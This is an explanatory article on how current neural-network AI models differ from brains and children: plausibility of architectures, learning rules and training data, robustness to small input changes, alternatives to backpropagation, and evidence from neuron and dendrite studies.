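# How current AI models differ from human brains and children, and how small input changes that people withstand affect them

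## What is claimed and the terms needed to judge it

Most current artificial intelligence runs on artificial neural networks, which are programs made of many simple connected units that engineers first modelled loosely on nerve cells. Scientists compare these networks with brains and with children, partly to learn how people think and partly to find out what the networks lack. The comparison covers how the networks are built, how they learn, and how they behave when their input changes slightly.

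*NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, January 2026) states that current AI models are "not biologically, cognitively, or developmentally plausible" and that they remain fragile on many cognitive tasks, where they suffer from "minor perturbations to which humans are robust". Its five authors work on neural computation, robotics and brain-inspired hardware in San Diego, Maryland and Zurich. The paper adapts the report of a workshop that the US National Science Foundation held in Arlington, Virginia, from 27 to 29 August 2025. The statement comes from the chapter on language and communication, whose working group included Evelina Fedorenko, an MIT neuroscientist who studies the brain's language system. It is an expert judgement given without a citation, so readers who want the evidence have to gather it from other sources.

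The sentence contains four claims:

- Biological implausibility: the models consist of parts, or use learning rules, that a brain could not have.
- Cognitive implausibility: the models process information in ways that do not match human behaviour, including human errors and limits.
- Developmental implausibility: the models learn from a kind, amount or order of experience that no child has.
- Fragility: small changes to the input, which people withstand, make the models perform worse.

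None of these implies any other. An aircraft flies even though it is a poor model of a bird. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) quotes a well-known AI textbook's point that artificial flight succeeded once the Wright brothers and others stopped imitating birds and turned to wind tunnels and aerodynamics. The three sorts of implausibility can also occur separately. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) examines a standard language model whose training text was cut down to roughly the amount a child hears. This makes the amount of the model's experience more childlike without making its parts more like a brain's.

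A fifth claim would be that the implausibility causes the fragility. The January sentence joins the two only with "and", but elsewhere in the paper Fellous and colleagues lean towards a causal reading. They write that training on text alone, without the grounding in perception and action that children have, makes language models fragile under systematic testing. They also propose adding modules that work like the cerebellum, to anticipate disturbances, and like the hippocampus, to recall relevant past experience quickly. They sensibly add that designers should start from a hypothesis about why a brain structure confers resilience and not copy it for its own sake. All of this is a hypothesis, and testing it requires an experiment that adds the brain-like feature, leaves the rest of the model unchanged and measures whether the model withstands more disturbance.

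### How a neural network works

The basic part is the artificial neuron, or unit. Here is one with two inputs, the brightness of two neighbouring pixels on a scale from 0 to 1:

```
left pixel   0.9  --- weight  2 --->  1.8  \


sum 1.6 ---> output 1.6
right pixel  0.2  --- weight -1 ---> -0.2  /
```

The unit multiplies each input by a weight, an adjustable number that sets how much that input counts. It adds the products and passes the sum through a fixed function, which in this example turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. This unit gives a large output when the left pixel is much brighter than the right, so it crudely detects one kind of edge. In *Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience*, Storrs and Kriegeskorte (2019) liken the output to the firing rate of an idealised nerve cell and the weights, loosely, to the strengths of its synapses.

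Training means changing the weights to reduce an error. Suppose the right output was 1.0, so the unit is off by 0.6. Lowering either weight would lower the output, but lowering the left one would do more because it multiplies the larger input. A training step changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the output. One step might change the weights from 2 to about 1.89 and from −1 to about −1.02, which lowers the output to about 1.50 and the error from 0.6 to about 0.5. Training then moves on to the next example.

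Real networks stack units in layers, so that the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. According to Storrs and Kriegeskorte, by 2019 networks that named the objects in photographs nearly as well as people typically had over a million units and ten or more layers between input and output. The weights start as small random numbers. Backpropagation, the usual method for finding how much each weight contributed to an error, works backwards from the output. After training, the weights normally stay fixed while the network is in use.

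Two designs matter most for the comparison with people. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in a picture; the two-pixel edge detector above could be one such filter. Its designers loosely based it on the visual cortex of mammals. A transformer weights each element of its input against the others, so how it processes the word "it" can depend on the noun that "it" stands for. Engineers use transformers for images as well as text. A language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word or a missing one. Nearly all current language models are transformers. The units they predict are tokens, which are pieces of text often shorter than a word. For example, "unbreakable" might enter the model as "un", "break" and "able".

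### What would make a model plausible

*Analyzing the Explanatory Power of Bionic Systems With the Minimal Cognitive Grid* defines plausibility in computational cognitive science as how accurately an artificial system reflects the natural mechanisms it is assumed to model. The system should fit current knowledge of those mechanisms and represent them adequately at some level of abstraction.

Whether a neural network counts as biologically plausible depends largely on the level of detail at which it is compared with the brain. Storrs and Kriegeskorte described neural networks as highly abstracted but as using "only biologically plausible computations", which seems to flatly contradict the January 2026 sentence. The two statements probably differ less about the facts than about which details count. Nerve cells can add up weighted inputs, at least roughly, but whether they could also carry out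 backpropagation is a separate question, so a network may be plausible in the first respect and not in the second.

Bradley Love, a cognitive scientist at University College London, goes further in *Levels of biological plausibility* (2020), arguing that claims of this sort are empty as they stand. A car consists of an engine, brakes and steering, the brakes consist of smaller parts, and so on down. No level is more real than the others, and in Love's view the same holds for a brain, whether one describes it by its molecules, its cells or its memory systems. He therefore sees no sense in calling a model biologically implausible because it leaves out the lower levels. He wants scientists to name the findings that a model should account for and then compare how well rival models fit them. In an example from his own work, two theories of how people sort things into categories fitted behaviour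 equally well, but brain imaging favoured one of them.

Love's objection does not refute the January claim, but its defenders need to replace "biologically implausible" with questions that can be answered, such as whether neurons could compute the changes that backpropagation makes, or whether activity inside a model resembles recordings from a brain.

Cognitive plausibility is harder to define, and *Review of Unsupervised POS Tagging and Its Implications on Language Acquisition* (2023) describes a specific criterion for it as difficult to develop. Researchers who model child learning often prefer the simpler of two learning algorithms because they assume intuitively that children cannot be doing anything very complicated. The review warns against relying on such intuitions, since experiments have found that children are sensitive to the statistics of what they hear. Storrs and Kriegeskorte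 offer criteria that are easier to test. In their view, matching human performance on a task is not strong evidence that a model does the task in the same way. A good model should also predict which items people get wrong, ideally image by image, and its performance should decline as people's does when the images are degraded.

Developmental plausibility at least has a working standard. BabyLM is a yearly competition to train language models on no more text than a person grows up with. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets out its current rules, which allow at most 100 million words and, in most cases, about ten passes through them. The organisers judge hundreds of repeated exposures to every input to be developmentally implausible. The 100 million words are meant to match everything an English-speaking child hears up to the age of about 12.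 Current large language models train on trillions of words (*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, 2026), more than ten thousand times as many. By this standard, the January claim is plainly right about the amount of experience, but the word count doesn't show whether the kind and order of experience matter too.

How much implausibility and fragility matter depends on what the model is for. Fellous and colleagues separate two goals, advancing the scientific understanding of minds and brains, and improving human lives. Fedorenko, in a personal statement printed with the workshop report, calls language models a "candidate model organism" for the study of language, a role no other animal can fill because none has language. Someone using a model this way needs it to resemble people in the respects under study, so implausibility in those respects is a defect, and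 so is coping with noise better than people do. Someone who wants a translation or a working program doesn't need this resemblance. Lake and colleagues call AI that makes no attempt to imitate human cognition a "perfectly reasonable and useful approach", and say their own criticisms have little bearing on it. For a tool, fragility is a problem in itself, but implausibility is a problem only if it leads to fragility or some other drawback, such as the expense of so much training text.

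### What counts as a minor change

A perturbation is a change to the input that should leave the right answer unchanged. Robustness is how well performance holds up under perturbation. The experiments that bear on the January claim use three kinds:

- A corruption is a change not aimed at any model, such as noise, blur or fog in a photograph. Typing errors are the nearest thing in text.
- An adversarial perturbation is a small change that someone has computed in order to make a model give a wrong answer.
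- A rewording alters the text of a question and keeps its meaning, for instance by giving the people in an arithmetic problem different names.

The two-pixel unit, with its original weights of 2 and −1, shows why it matters whether a change is aimed. Brightening both pixels by 0.1 raises the output by only 0.1, because the two effects partly cancel. Darkening the left pixel by 0.1 and brightening the right one by 0.1 lowers the output by 0.3. Each pixel changes by the same amount in both cases, but anyone who knows the weights can pick the more damaging combination.

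The claim is also a comparison between models and people. A drop in a model's score on altered inputs supports it only if people's scores drop less on the same inputs. The evidence therefore has to include a human baseline, which is the measured performance of people on those inputs. Many well-known demonstrations do not include one.

An experiment with the video game Breakout is an example. The player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network on the standard game by reinforcement learning (trial and error with the score as the reward). They then moved the paddle up by a few pixels and had the network play without further training. It averaged 0.60 points per game. A version that also received the positions of the objects averaged 11.10, and their own method,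 which learns explicit rules of cause and effect, averaged 41.42.

The result is striking but weaker evidence than it looks. Kansky and colleagues did not report the trained networks' scores on the standard game, so the size of the drop is unknown. The networks had trained on only 200,000 frames, while later work with Atari games commonly uses 200 million. Kansky and colleagues also stated that people have no trouble with such variations, but did not test this.

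Eight years later, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) did test people, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. They recruited about 130 volunteers online, gave each 10 to 15 minutes of practice on one of 15 Atari games, and then scored them on the original and an altered version. People improved on 13 of the games, slipped slightly on one and did clearly worse on Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze had changed. The best of the standard trained networks lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15.

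Earlier work on the game Pong suggests a reason. The computer opponent's paddle follows the ball, and trained AI players had learned to rely on the opponent's position, a shortcut that worked only in the original game. They did worse once the opponent was hidden or behaved differently.

Blüml and colleagues chose games where they already knew most networks did badly and expected people to cope, so their study shows that the gap exists but gives little evidence of its average size. Many of their alterations are also more than perturbations in the strict sense. For example, stopping all the traffic in a road-crossing game makes the game easier and changes the best moves. Others are very small, such as shifting the shields in Space Invaders by one or three pixels.

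These players are small networks, each trained on a single game, so they are a poor guide to what the leading systems can do. As of December 2026, the strongest AI models pass professional examinations, write and debug working software, and solve open problems in mathematics. Any fragility they have exists alongside those abilities.

*NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026; draft dated 1 October 2026), a successor paper by the workshop's participants, does not repeat the January sentence. It describes the leading language models as "impressively robust" within language, able to handle paraphrased questions, ambiguous prompts and unusual formatting. Its concerns about brittleness are now mostly about the physical world, such as self-driving cars that fail in rare situations and robot hands that fail when an object differs modestly from the ones in training. The later paper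 is considerably more favourable to the models on language than the January paper, but it also gives no measurements to support its judgement.

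## Compare the learning rule with what neurons can do

Scientists began to doubt that the brain learns by backpropagation soon after the algorithm became popular in the 1980s. *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* (Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues, 2018) calls it "impossible to implement in a real brain". One of the paper's co-authors is Geoffrey Hinton, who helped make backpropagation popular. The quote refers to the algorithm exactly as computers run it. It is harder to say whether brains could do something close to it.

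Backpropagation performs credit assignment, which means working out which connections to change, and in which direction, to reduce an error. This is easy for connections next to the output but harder for those deeper in the network, because their effect depends on everything between them and the output.

### Backpropagation in a two-layer network

The smallest useful example has one input, one hidden unit (a unit between input and output) and one output. To keep the arithmetic simple, each unit just passes on its weighted input:

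```
input 1 --- lower weight 0.5 ---> hidden 0.5 --- upper weight 2 ---> output 1

(target 0)
```

The output is 1 and should be 0, so the error is 1. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, which here is half the square of the error, or 0.5. The gradient of a weight is the rate at which the loss rises as the weight rises.

The gradient for the upper weight is the error times the activity that the weight multiplies, 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The lower weight affects the output only through the upper weight, which doubles any change in the hidden unit, so the gradient for the lower weight is the error times the upper weight times the input, 1 × 2 × 1 = 2. Raising the lower weight from 0.5 to 0.51 raises the output to 1.02 and the loss to 0.5202. The loss rises by about 0.02 for a change of 0.01 in the weight, which matches the gradient of 2.

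A training step subtracts a fixed fraction of the gradient from each weight. With a fraction of 0.1, the lower weight falls from 0.5 to 0.3 and the upper weight from 2 to 1.95, and the output drops from 1 to 0.585.

Real networks have many units per layer, each with a curved function f applied to its sum. Lin, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training*, set out the equations for any number of layers. For two layers, leaving out constant offsets, they come to this:

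```
forward:   a1 = W1 x        h = f(a1)        y = W2 h
backward:  e2 = y - t
           e1 = (W2ᵀ e2) * f'(a1)
changes:   W2 falls by  η e2 hᵀ
           W1 falls by  η e1 xᵀ
```

W1 and W2 are tables of the lower and upper weights, t is the target, η is the fraction, and f′ is the slope of f at each unit's current input. W2ᵀ, the transpose of W2, is the upper table with its rows and columns swapped. When the output errors are multiplied by W2ᵀ, each hidden unit gets the sum of the errors of the outputs it feeds, each multiplied by the weight of the connection to that output. The unit then multiplies this sum by its own slope, because small changes to the input of a unit on a flat part of its curve don't affect the output. A deeper network repeats the line for e1 at every hidden layer, from the top down.

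### The steps that neurons seem unable to carry out

The multiplication by W2ᵀ has drawn the most criticism. In the example, correcting the lower weight requires the number 2, which is the strength of a different synapse, further along, on another cell. Stephen Grossberg named this the weight transport problem. Francis Crick objected in 1989 that the algorithm seemed to need information to travel rapidly backwards along axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output. *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning* (Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues, 2016) notes that signals do travel backwards along axons, but orders of magnitude too slowly. A second set of connections could carry the errors down instead, but they would need the same strengths as the forward connections. Brain areas commonly connect in both directions, but nobody has found so exact a match.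 According to *Towards deep learning with segregated dendrites* (Guerguiev, Lillicrap and Richards, 2017), the early visual areas would need precise information about billions of synapses.

Another difficulty is in the last line, which changes a lower weight by the product of e1 and x. A synapse has access to x, the activity arriving at it, and to the activity of the cell it sits on. Most biological theories of learning use rules based only on those two quantities, which neuroscientists call Hebbian rules. But e1 comes from a mistake made elsewhere. Dopamine and similar chemicals do signal success and failure, but they send the same signal to large groups of cells. Lillicrap and colleagues explain that learning from a shared signal is possible but slow, because the more neurons there are, the harder it is to tell what each one contributed.

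An error specific to each neuron raises another problem because it can be negative, and a neuron cannot fire a negative number of spikes. A neuron could represent the sign by firing above or below a resting rate, but Guerguiev and colleagues point out that as learning succeeds and errors shrink, random variation in firing would keep flipping the sign, so synapses would strengthen when they should weaken. Bartunov and colleagues list the need for signed signals among the weaker objections, so experts disagree about how much this problem matters.

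Backpropagation also runs its forward and backward passes separately. Activities travel up the network first, then errors travel down without changing those activities. According to *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* (Galloni, Peddada and colleagues, 2025), neurons in the brain constantly send and receive signals in both directions, and feedback from higher areas changes the activity of lower neurons.

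The slope f′ is also a problem. Most neurons communicate by spikes, which are all or nothing, so a graph of spiking against input is a step. Its slope is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined. The learning rule multiplies the error by this slope, so a slope of zero erases the error. Engineers who train artificial spiking networks usually use the slope of a smooth curve instead in the backward pass, called a surrogate gradient. Ikemoto (2026), in *Reconstructing Backpropagation from Forward Fluctuations in Noise-modulated Neural Networks*, objects that this slope is chosen by hand and is unrelated to what the network computes in the forward pass. The problem largely disappears if a unit represents a neuron's average firing rate, which can vary smoothly.

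### Feedback alignment

Lillicrap and colleagues removed weight transport by replacing W2ᵀ with a fixed table of random numbers, B. If the random feedback weight in the worked example is 0.7, the lower weight's correction is 1 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 instead of 2. With the same fraction of 0.1, the weight falls to 0.43 instead of 0.3, a smaller step in the right direction. In a larger network, the random feedback helps as long as its correction is, on average, within 90 degrees of the one backpropagation would give.

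A random feedback weight has an even chance of having the wrong sign, but the forward weights adapt to the feedback, which keeps half the hidden units from learning the wrong thing. If the example starts again with an upper weight of −2, a target of 1 and the same feedback weight of 0.7, the output is −1 and the error is −2. Backpropagation would lower the lower weight, but the random feedback raises it, and over the first few steps the output falls from −1 to about −1.5. The upper weight still learns by its ordinary rule, which multiplies the error by the hidden unit's activity. Because the positive feedback weight has been increasing that activity, the upper weight rises faster and faster, and on the ninth step it turns positive. It then has the same sign as the feedback weight, so the corrections go in the right direction, and the output settles at 1 with an upper weight of about 0.5.

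Information about the feedback weight has therefore passed into the lower weight and then into the upper one. Lillicrap and colleagues measured the same effect in larger networks. The angle between the random corrections and the exact ones began near 90 degrees and soon shrank, though it never reached zero. On a standard test of handwritten digits, the error rate was 2.1% with feedback alignment and 2.4% with backpropagation. When they randomly deleted half of the connections from both the forward and the feedback tables, the error rate with feedback alignment was still only 2.4%. In another version, which had noisy on-off units and ran forward and feedback signals at the same time, it was 1.8%.

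The method does not answer other objections. Each hidden neuron still needs its own signed error, which still arrives by a route that affects learning without affecting activity. The method also performs worse as networks get deeper, according to *Deep Learning With Asymmetric Connections and Hebbian Updates*. A variant called direct feedback alignment sends the output error straight to every hidden layer through separate random tables, so no layer has to wait for the one above.

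### Target propagation

Target propagation sends desired activities down through the network, instead of the errors that backpropagation sends. Each layer has feedback connections that learn to undo its forward computation, and these convert the desired output into target activities for the hidden units. The lower weights then change to bring the hidden units' activities closer to those targets.

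The upper weight in the original example is 2, so the feedback connection that undoes it has a weight of 0.5. A desired output of 0 gives a desired hidden activity of 0.5 × 0 = 0. The actual hidden activity is 0.5, so the lower weight should fall. The feedback connection can learn its weight by being trained to reconstruct the hidden activity from the output, so no synapse needs a copy of another synapse's strength.

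Learned inverses are never perfect, which does more damage than one might expect. Say the feedback weight has only reached 0.4, and the output of 1 happens to be correct. Plain target propagation would ask for a hidden activity of 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 and would spoil a network that was already right. Difference target propagation, a refinement, adds back the error of reconstruction:

```
target for hidden = feedback(desired output) + [ hidden - feedback(actual output) ]
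                  = 0.4                      + [ 0.5    - 0.4 ]  =  0.5
```

When the output is right, nothing changes. The refined method originally still used weight transport in one step. Every picture labelled "dog" has the same desired output, which is too little information to set targets for perhaps a thousand hidden units, so the inventors computed the targets for the last hidden layer with ordinary gradients. When Bartunov and colleagues removed that step to make the method fully free of weight transport, it performed clearly worse.

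### Predictive coding and prospective configuration

In a predictive coding network, the activity of each layer may differ from what the layer before it predicts. The sum of the squared differences, halved, is the network's energy. For the small example, with h for the hidden activity, it is

```
energy = 1/2 (h - 0.5)²  +  1/2 (output - 2h)²
```

Learning then takes three steps:

1. The input stays at 1 and the output is held at its target, 0.
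2. The hidden activity moves until the energy is as low as it can go, which happens at h = 0.1.
3. Each weight changes to reduce the difference that remains at its own end. The lower weight predicted 0.5 and the activity is 0.1, so its correction is −0.4. The upper weight predicted 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 and the output is 0. Its correction is −0.2 times the hidden activity of 0.1, or only −0.02.

Before any weight changes, the hidden unit therefore moves towards the activity it should have. In backpropagation the weights change first, and the activity changes the next time the input appears. In *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024) call the activity-first order "prospective configuration" and argue that the brain learns this way rather than by approximating backpropagation.

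They illustrate the difference with a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but, perhaps because of an ear injury, hears nothing. Backpropagation weakens the connections that lead from the sight of the river to the sound. Some of those connections also serve the smell, so the bear becomes less likely to expect salmon, although that expectation was correct. On a larger scale, this kind of interference can make networks forget what they learned earlier.

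A numerical example shows how the settling step helps. Suppose an input of 1 feeds a hidden unit through a weight of 1, and the hidden unit feeds "sound" and "smell" outputs through weights of 1 each. The correct outputs are 0 for sound and 1 for smell. A backpropagation step that cuts the sound prediction from 1 to 0.64 also cuts the smell prediction to 0.80. In the predictive coding network, the hidden activity first settles at two thirds, which makes the smell prediction too low. The weight to the smell output then increases to compensate for this error. When the sound prediction falls to the same 0.64, the smell prediction falls only to 0.92.

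Song and colleagues found that a 15-layer image network learned faster this way than with backpropagation when each method used its own best step size. They also report advantages in settings closer to an animal's life, such as learning from one experience at a time, and a better match to several human and rat learning experiments. Backpropagation works best when it averages over many examples before each change, so one-at-a-time tests put it at a disadvantage. But animals face the same conditions, so the comparison is relevant to brains even if it matters less to engineers.

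Predictive coding makes the error local, but its standard form still requires weight transport. While the hidden unit settles, it receives the output's difference multiplied by the upper weight, so the backward connection must match the forward one. Settling also takes time, and Bartunov and colleagues doubt that any process of this kind would be fast enough for a brain that has to act in real time.

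### How well the alternatives scale

A learning rule that works only on handwritten digits explains little about how a brain learns to read, drive and recognise thousands of objects, so Bartunov and colleagues tested several of the rules on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They measured top-5 error, the share of pictures for which the right category is not among the network's five best guesses. They also avoided convolution, which requires many separate neurons to keep exactly equal weights and has no known counterpart in biology.

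Some variants came close to backpropagation on digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. On ImageNet all of them failed badly. The lowest top-5 error for difference target propagation was 94.6%, compared with 99.5% for random guessing. Bartunov and colleagues argued that the brain's own learning rule must be powerful, because people learn many things for which evolution did not prepare them. They were answering the objection that a low score shows little, since a brain also has wiring shaped by evolution and several kinds of plasticity that these networks lack. They did not rule out that better tuning would help.

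Some alternatives to backpropagation have come close to its accuracy. One approach lets the backward connections learn to match the forward ones. The weight mirror method estimates each forward weight by injecting noise into one layer and measuring how the next layer responds. The Kolen–Pollack method gives corresponding forward and backward synapses the same change at every step, and a little weight decay makes their starting differences fade. The survey *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026) cites ImageNet results for both methods within about one percentage point of backpropagation. *The brain as a blueprint* (Etter, 2025) reports that feedback that copies only the signs of the forward weights has also come close in some cases.

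Predictive coding has advanced quickly since 2025. *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks* (2025) describes a network with 15 hidden layers that performed nearly as well as one trained with backpropagation on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025), a thesis, reports training networks with more than 100 layers, but only on simple tasks. In *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026) trained a 10-layer convolutional network on ImageNet's full-size photographs.

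The table also includes a result from Lin and colleagues, who improved direct feedback alignment by giving each hidden layer a small helper network to shape its feedback. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 categories. The networks differ between rows, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

| Learning rule | Test | Its error | Backpropagation's error | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
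| Difference target propagation | ImageNet, top-5 | 94.6% | 49.1% | Bartunov and colleagues |
| Feedback alignment | ImageNet, top-5 | 82.5% | 49.1% | Bartunov and colleagues |
| Weight mirror | ImageNet, best guess only | 23.4% | 22.9% | Al Mubasher and Awad |
| Kolen–Pollack | ImageNet, best guess only | 23.9% | 22.9% | Al Mubasher and Awad |
| Predictive coding with small nudges | ImageNet, top-5 | 13.2% | 12.2% | Kerjan and colleagues |
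| Direct feedback alignment with helper networks | CIFAR-100 | 49.6% | 32.0% | Lin and colleagues |

The learning rules that nearly match backpropagation's performance are the ones most similar to it. The weight mirror and the Kolen–Pollack method solve weight transport but keep the rest of the algorithm, including the separate pass for signed errors. Kerjan and colleagues nudged the output slightly towards its target and slightly away, then compared the two settled states, whereas Song and colleagues hold the output at its target. As the nudges shrink, the resulting weight changes converge to those of backpropagation. On a smaller version of ImageNet, nudging did much better than a method that moves the output directly towards the target. So the predictive coding result that scales best depends little on the activity-first learning that Song and colleagues regard as the brain's advantage.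 Kerjan and colleagues acknowledge that comparing two states is harder to justify from neuroscience, but a version that needs only one remained competitive.

Rules that obey more biological constraints still lose accuracy. *Diffusing Blame* (Yamada, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) trained networks without weight transport and under Dale's principle, by which a neuron either excites all its targets or inhibits them all. The networks reached 96.7% accuracy on digits but only 61.7% on CIFAR-10. In the same study, direct feedback alignment without Dale's principle scored 97.6% and 69.1%, so the gap was wider on the harder task. The helper networks of Lin and colleagues still use some weight transport, because each one has two layers and computes its feedback from its own transposed weights.

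None of these experiments trained a large language model. Al Mubasher and Awad conclude that the largest systems still depend on backpropagation or methods closely derived from it, so the January claim is right about the learning rule for the models people use. Supporting its wider suggestion that brains learn quite differently requires evidence from brains.

### Teaching signals in the mouse cortex

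Theorists had long suspected that the shape of neurons might solve part of the problem. Pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, receive sensory input near the cell body and feedback from higher areas at the far end of a long branch, the apical dendrite. Guerguiev and colleagues showed in simulation that a neuron could use the far end to compute its own error, with no separate error pathway. Their network learned handwritten digits better than a single-layer network, but it still alternated between two phases.

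Galloni and colleagues built a more detailed version. While their network processes a picture, inhibitory cells learn to cancel the feedback arriving at each apical dendrite. A teaching signal then pushes the output neurons towards the right answer. This changes the feedback, and the part that the inhibitory cells fail to cancel in each dendrite determines whether that neuron strengthens or weakens its inputs. The leftover signal also slightly changes the neuron's firing, which passes the correction to the layer below.

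Such ideas are hard to test in animals because nobody knows how much a given neuron contributes to an ordinary skill, so an experimenter cannot tell which neurons should become more active and which less. Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* by setting the neurons' contributions themselves. *Nature* published the study in February 2026, but the figures below come from the January 2025 preprint.

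The researchers picked 8 or 10 pyramidal neurons in the retrosplenial cortex of each of six mice and randomly split each mouse's neurons into two equal groups. The mouse watched a striped pattern on a screen. Activity in one group rotated the stripes towards a horizontal target, and activity in the other rotated them away. If the mouse reached the target within 28 seconds, it received a drop of sugar water. The two groups were mixed together in the same small patch of cortex, so a mouse could not succeed by making the whole patch more active. Over two weeks the mice improved, mainly by reducing activity in the group that rotated the stripes away from the target.

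Meanwhile, a microscope recorded activity at two points on each neuron, one close to the cell body and one far up the dendrite. Activity at the two points usually rises and falls together, so Francioni and colleagues measured how much stronger or weaker the dendrite's response was than the cell body's activity would predict. Using this difference across many neurons, a simple classifier distinguished rewarded from unrewarded trials with 63% accuracy. Using only the two seconds before a trial ended, it predicted whether the trial would succeed with 57% accuracy. Chance is 50%, so the signal carries information about the task, but little of it could be read from the recorded neurons.

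More importantly, the two groups responded differently, whereas a broadcast signal like dopamine should affect both in the same way. When the stripes moved towards the target, dendritic responses were relatively strong in the helpful neurons and relatively weak in the unhelpful ones. When the stripes moved away, the pattern reversed. All six mice showed this pattern, and it persisted when the analysis included only neurons whose cell bodies were equally active in both situations. A random number generator had assigned the neurons their roles, so the difference cannot come from what they did before the experiment.

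In other mice, the researchers used light to switch on inhibitory cells that suppress apical dendrites. This eliminated the opposite signals and impaired learning. MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, the team's department, says of the published study that mice "failed to learn the task" when the signals were inhibited.

This is good evidence that cortical neurons receive signals fitted to their individual roles, but weaker evidence that those signals drive learning. Switching on inhibition throughout the task reduces dendritic activity in general, so it might have disrupted learning in some other way. Francioni and colleagues measured activity, not the strength of synapses, and they leave open how much the signals guide changes in synapses and how much they belong to the moment-to-moment processing of the task.

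The signals also differ from those in backpropagation because they followed the change in the error rather than its size. In backpropagation, an error that stays at 1 keeps changing the weights until it shrinks. A signal that follows the change would fall to zero as soon as the error stopped changing, however large the error was. Francioni and colleagues consider their data compatible with difference target propagation as well, and they do not claim to have identified the brain's algorithm.

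Critics of backpropagation used to have two strong arguments: that the brain lacks the exact copies of forward weights it requires, and that cortex could not deliver a separate teaching signal to each neuron. The mouse study contradicts the second argument but does not address the first. Literal backpropagation can still fairly be called biologically implausible, but the brain may have something resembling its neuron-by-neuron corrections. Where the signals come from is the open question most relevant to backpropagation. They could arise locally at each stage of processing, arrive through chemicals such as dopamine, or pass down from one stage to the next, as errors do in an artificial network. Deciding between these would require recordings from more than one stage at once.

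## Compare the units, wiring and activity with recordings from brains

A model trained by a rule that neurons could carry out would still consist of artificial units, which reduce a neuron to a weighted sum passed through a fixed curve. Neuroscientists call this simplification a point neuron because it gives the cell no extent in space. It also leaves out time, although both where and when inputs arrive affect a real neuron's output.

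### Timing and dendrites

The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron is the most common simple model that includes time. Incoming current raises the voltage, the voltage leaks away between inputs, and the neuron fires when it reaches a threshold. Al Mubasher and Awad give the equation:

```
τ dV/dt = -(V - E) + R I
```

V is the voltage, E its resting level, I the incoming current, R the resistance of the membrane, and τ a time constant that sets how slowly the voltage leaks away. Suppose τ is 20 milliseconds, each input raises the voltage by 10 millivolts, and the threshold is 15 millivolts above rest. Two inputs that arrive together raise the voltage by 20 millivolts and make the neuron fire. If they arrive 20 milliseconds apart, the effect of the first has shrunk to 3.7 millivolts when the second arrives, and the total of 13.7 millivolts is below the threshold. A standard artificial unit would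 simply add the two inputs.

An input's position matters because a cortical neuron receives thousands of inputs along its dendrites, the branching fibres that lead to the cell body. *Local processors* (Hu, Glatz and Palmer, 2026) reviews the evidence that dendrites are active, meaning they produce their own electrical spikes and can respond to several inputs more strongly than the sum of the separate responses. Neuroscientists used to regard dendrites as passive cables.

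One kind of dendritic spike depends on NMDA receptors, which are channels in the membrane at a synapse. The channel passes current only if the sending cell has released its transmitter and the nearby membrane is already excited enough to push out a magnesium ion that blocks the pore. Neighbouring synapses that are active together can therefore set off a spike that none could cause alone. The spike spreads only about 30 micrometres along the branch and lasts 50 to 100 milliseconds. So a branch can act roughly like an AND gate before its signal reaches the cell body.

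*Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* describes human dendrites that spike in response to either of two inputs but not to both together, an operation called exclusive-or. No single artificial unit of the usual kind can do this, because if either input alone is enough to turn the unit on, the two together give a larger sum and turn it on as well. An artificial network needs a hidden layer to compute exclusive-or.

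### How large a network can imitate one neuron

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, measured the complexity of one neuron by training artificial networks to imitate a detailed computer simulation of a pyramidal cell from the rat cortex. They fed random spikes to the simulated cell's synapses and used backpropagation to train a network to predict, from the same spikes, in which milliseconds the cell would fire.

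They also tried simpler targets. In the table, accuracy is the chance that the network gives a higher score to a random millisecond with a spike than to one without, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Simulated target | Network that imitated it well | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire neuron | 1 hidden unit | 0.997 |
| Pyramidal cell without NMDA receptors | 1 hidden layer of 128 units | 0.991 |
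| Complete pyramidal cell | 7 hidden layers of 128 channels each | 0.991 |

Most of the extra depth therefore comes from the NMDA receptors. The version published in *Neuron*, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), reports that five to eight layers are needed. ELSC, the researchers' institute in Jerusalem, equates this to about 600 to 900 point neurons per cortical neuron in its *In the Spotlight*.

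Beniaguev and colleagues point out that these figures are upper bounds, because their training might have missed a smaller network. The figures also depend on how closely the network must match the neuron. According to *Dendrites and Efficiency*, earlier studies tried to match only a realistic neuron's average firing rate, and one from 2003 concluded that this takes at least two layers. The artificial unit also represents an average rate, so predicting every millisecond is a harder test than it was designed for. A neuron also can't learn everything that a seven-layer network can. Beniaguev and colleagues suggest that only the first layer, which corresponds to the synapses, can change with experience, while the other layers represent fixed properties of the cell.

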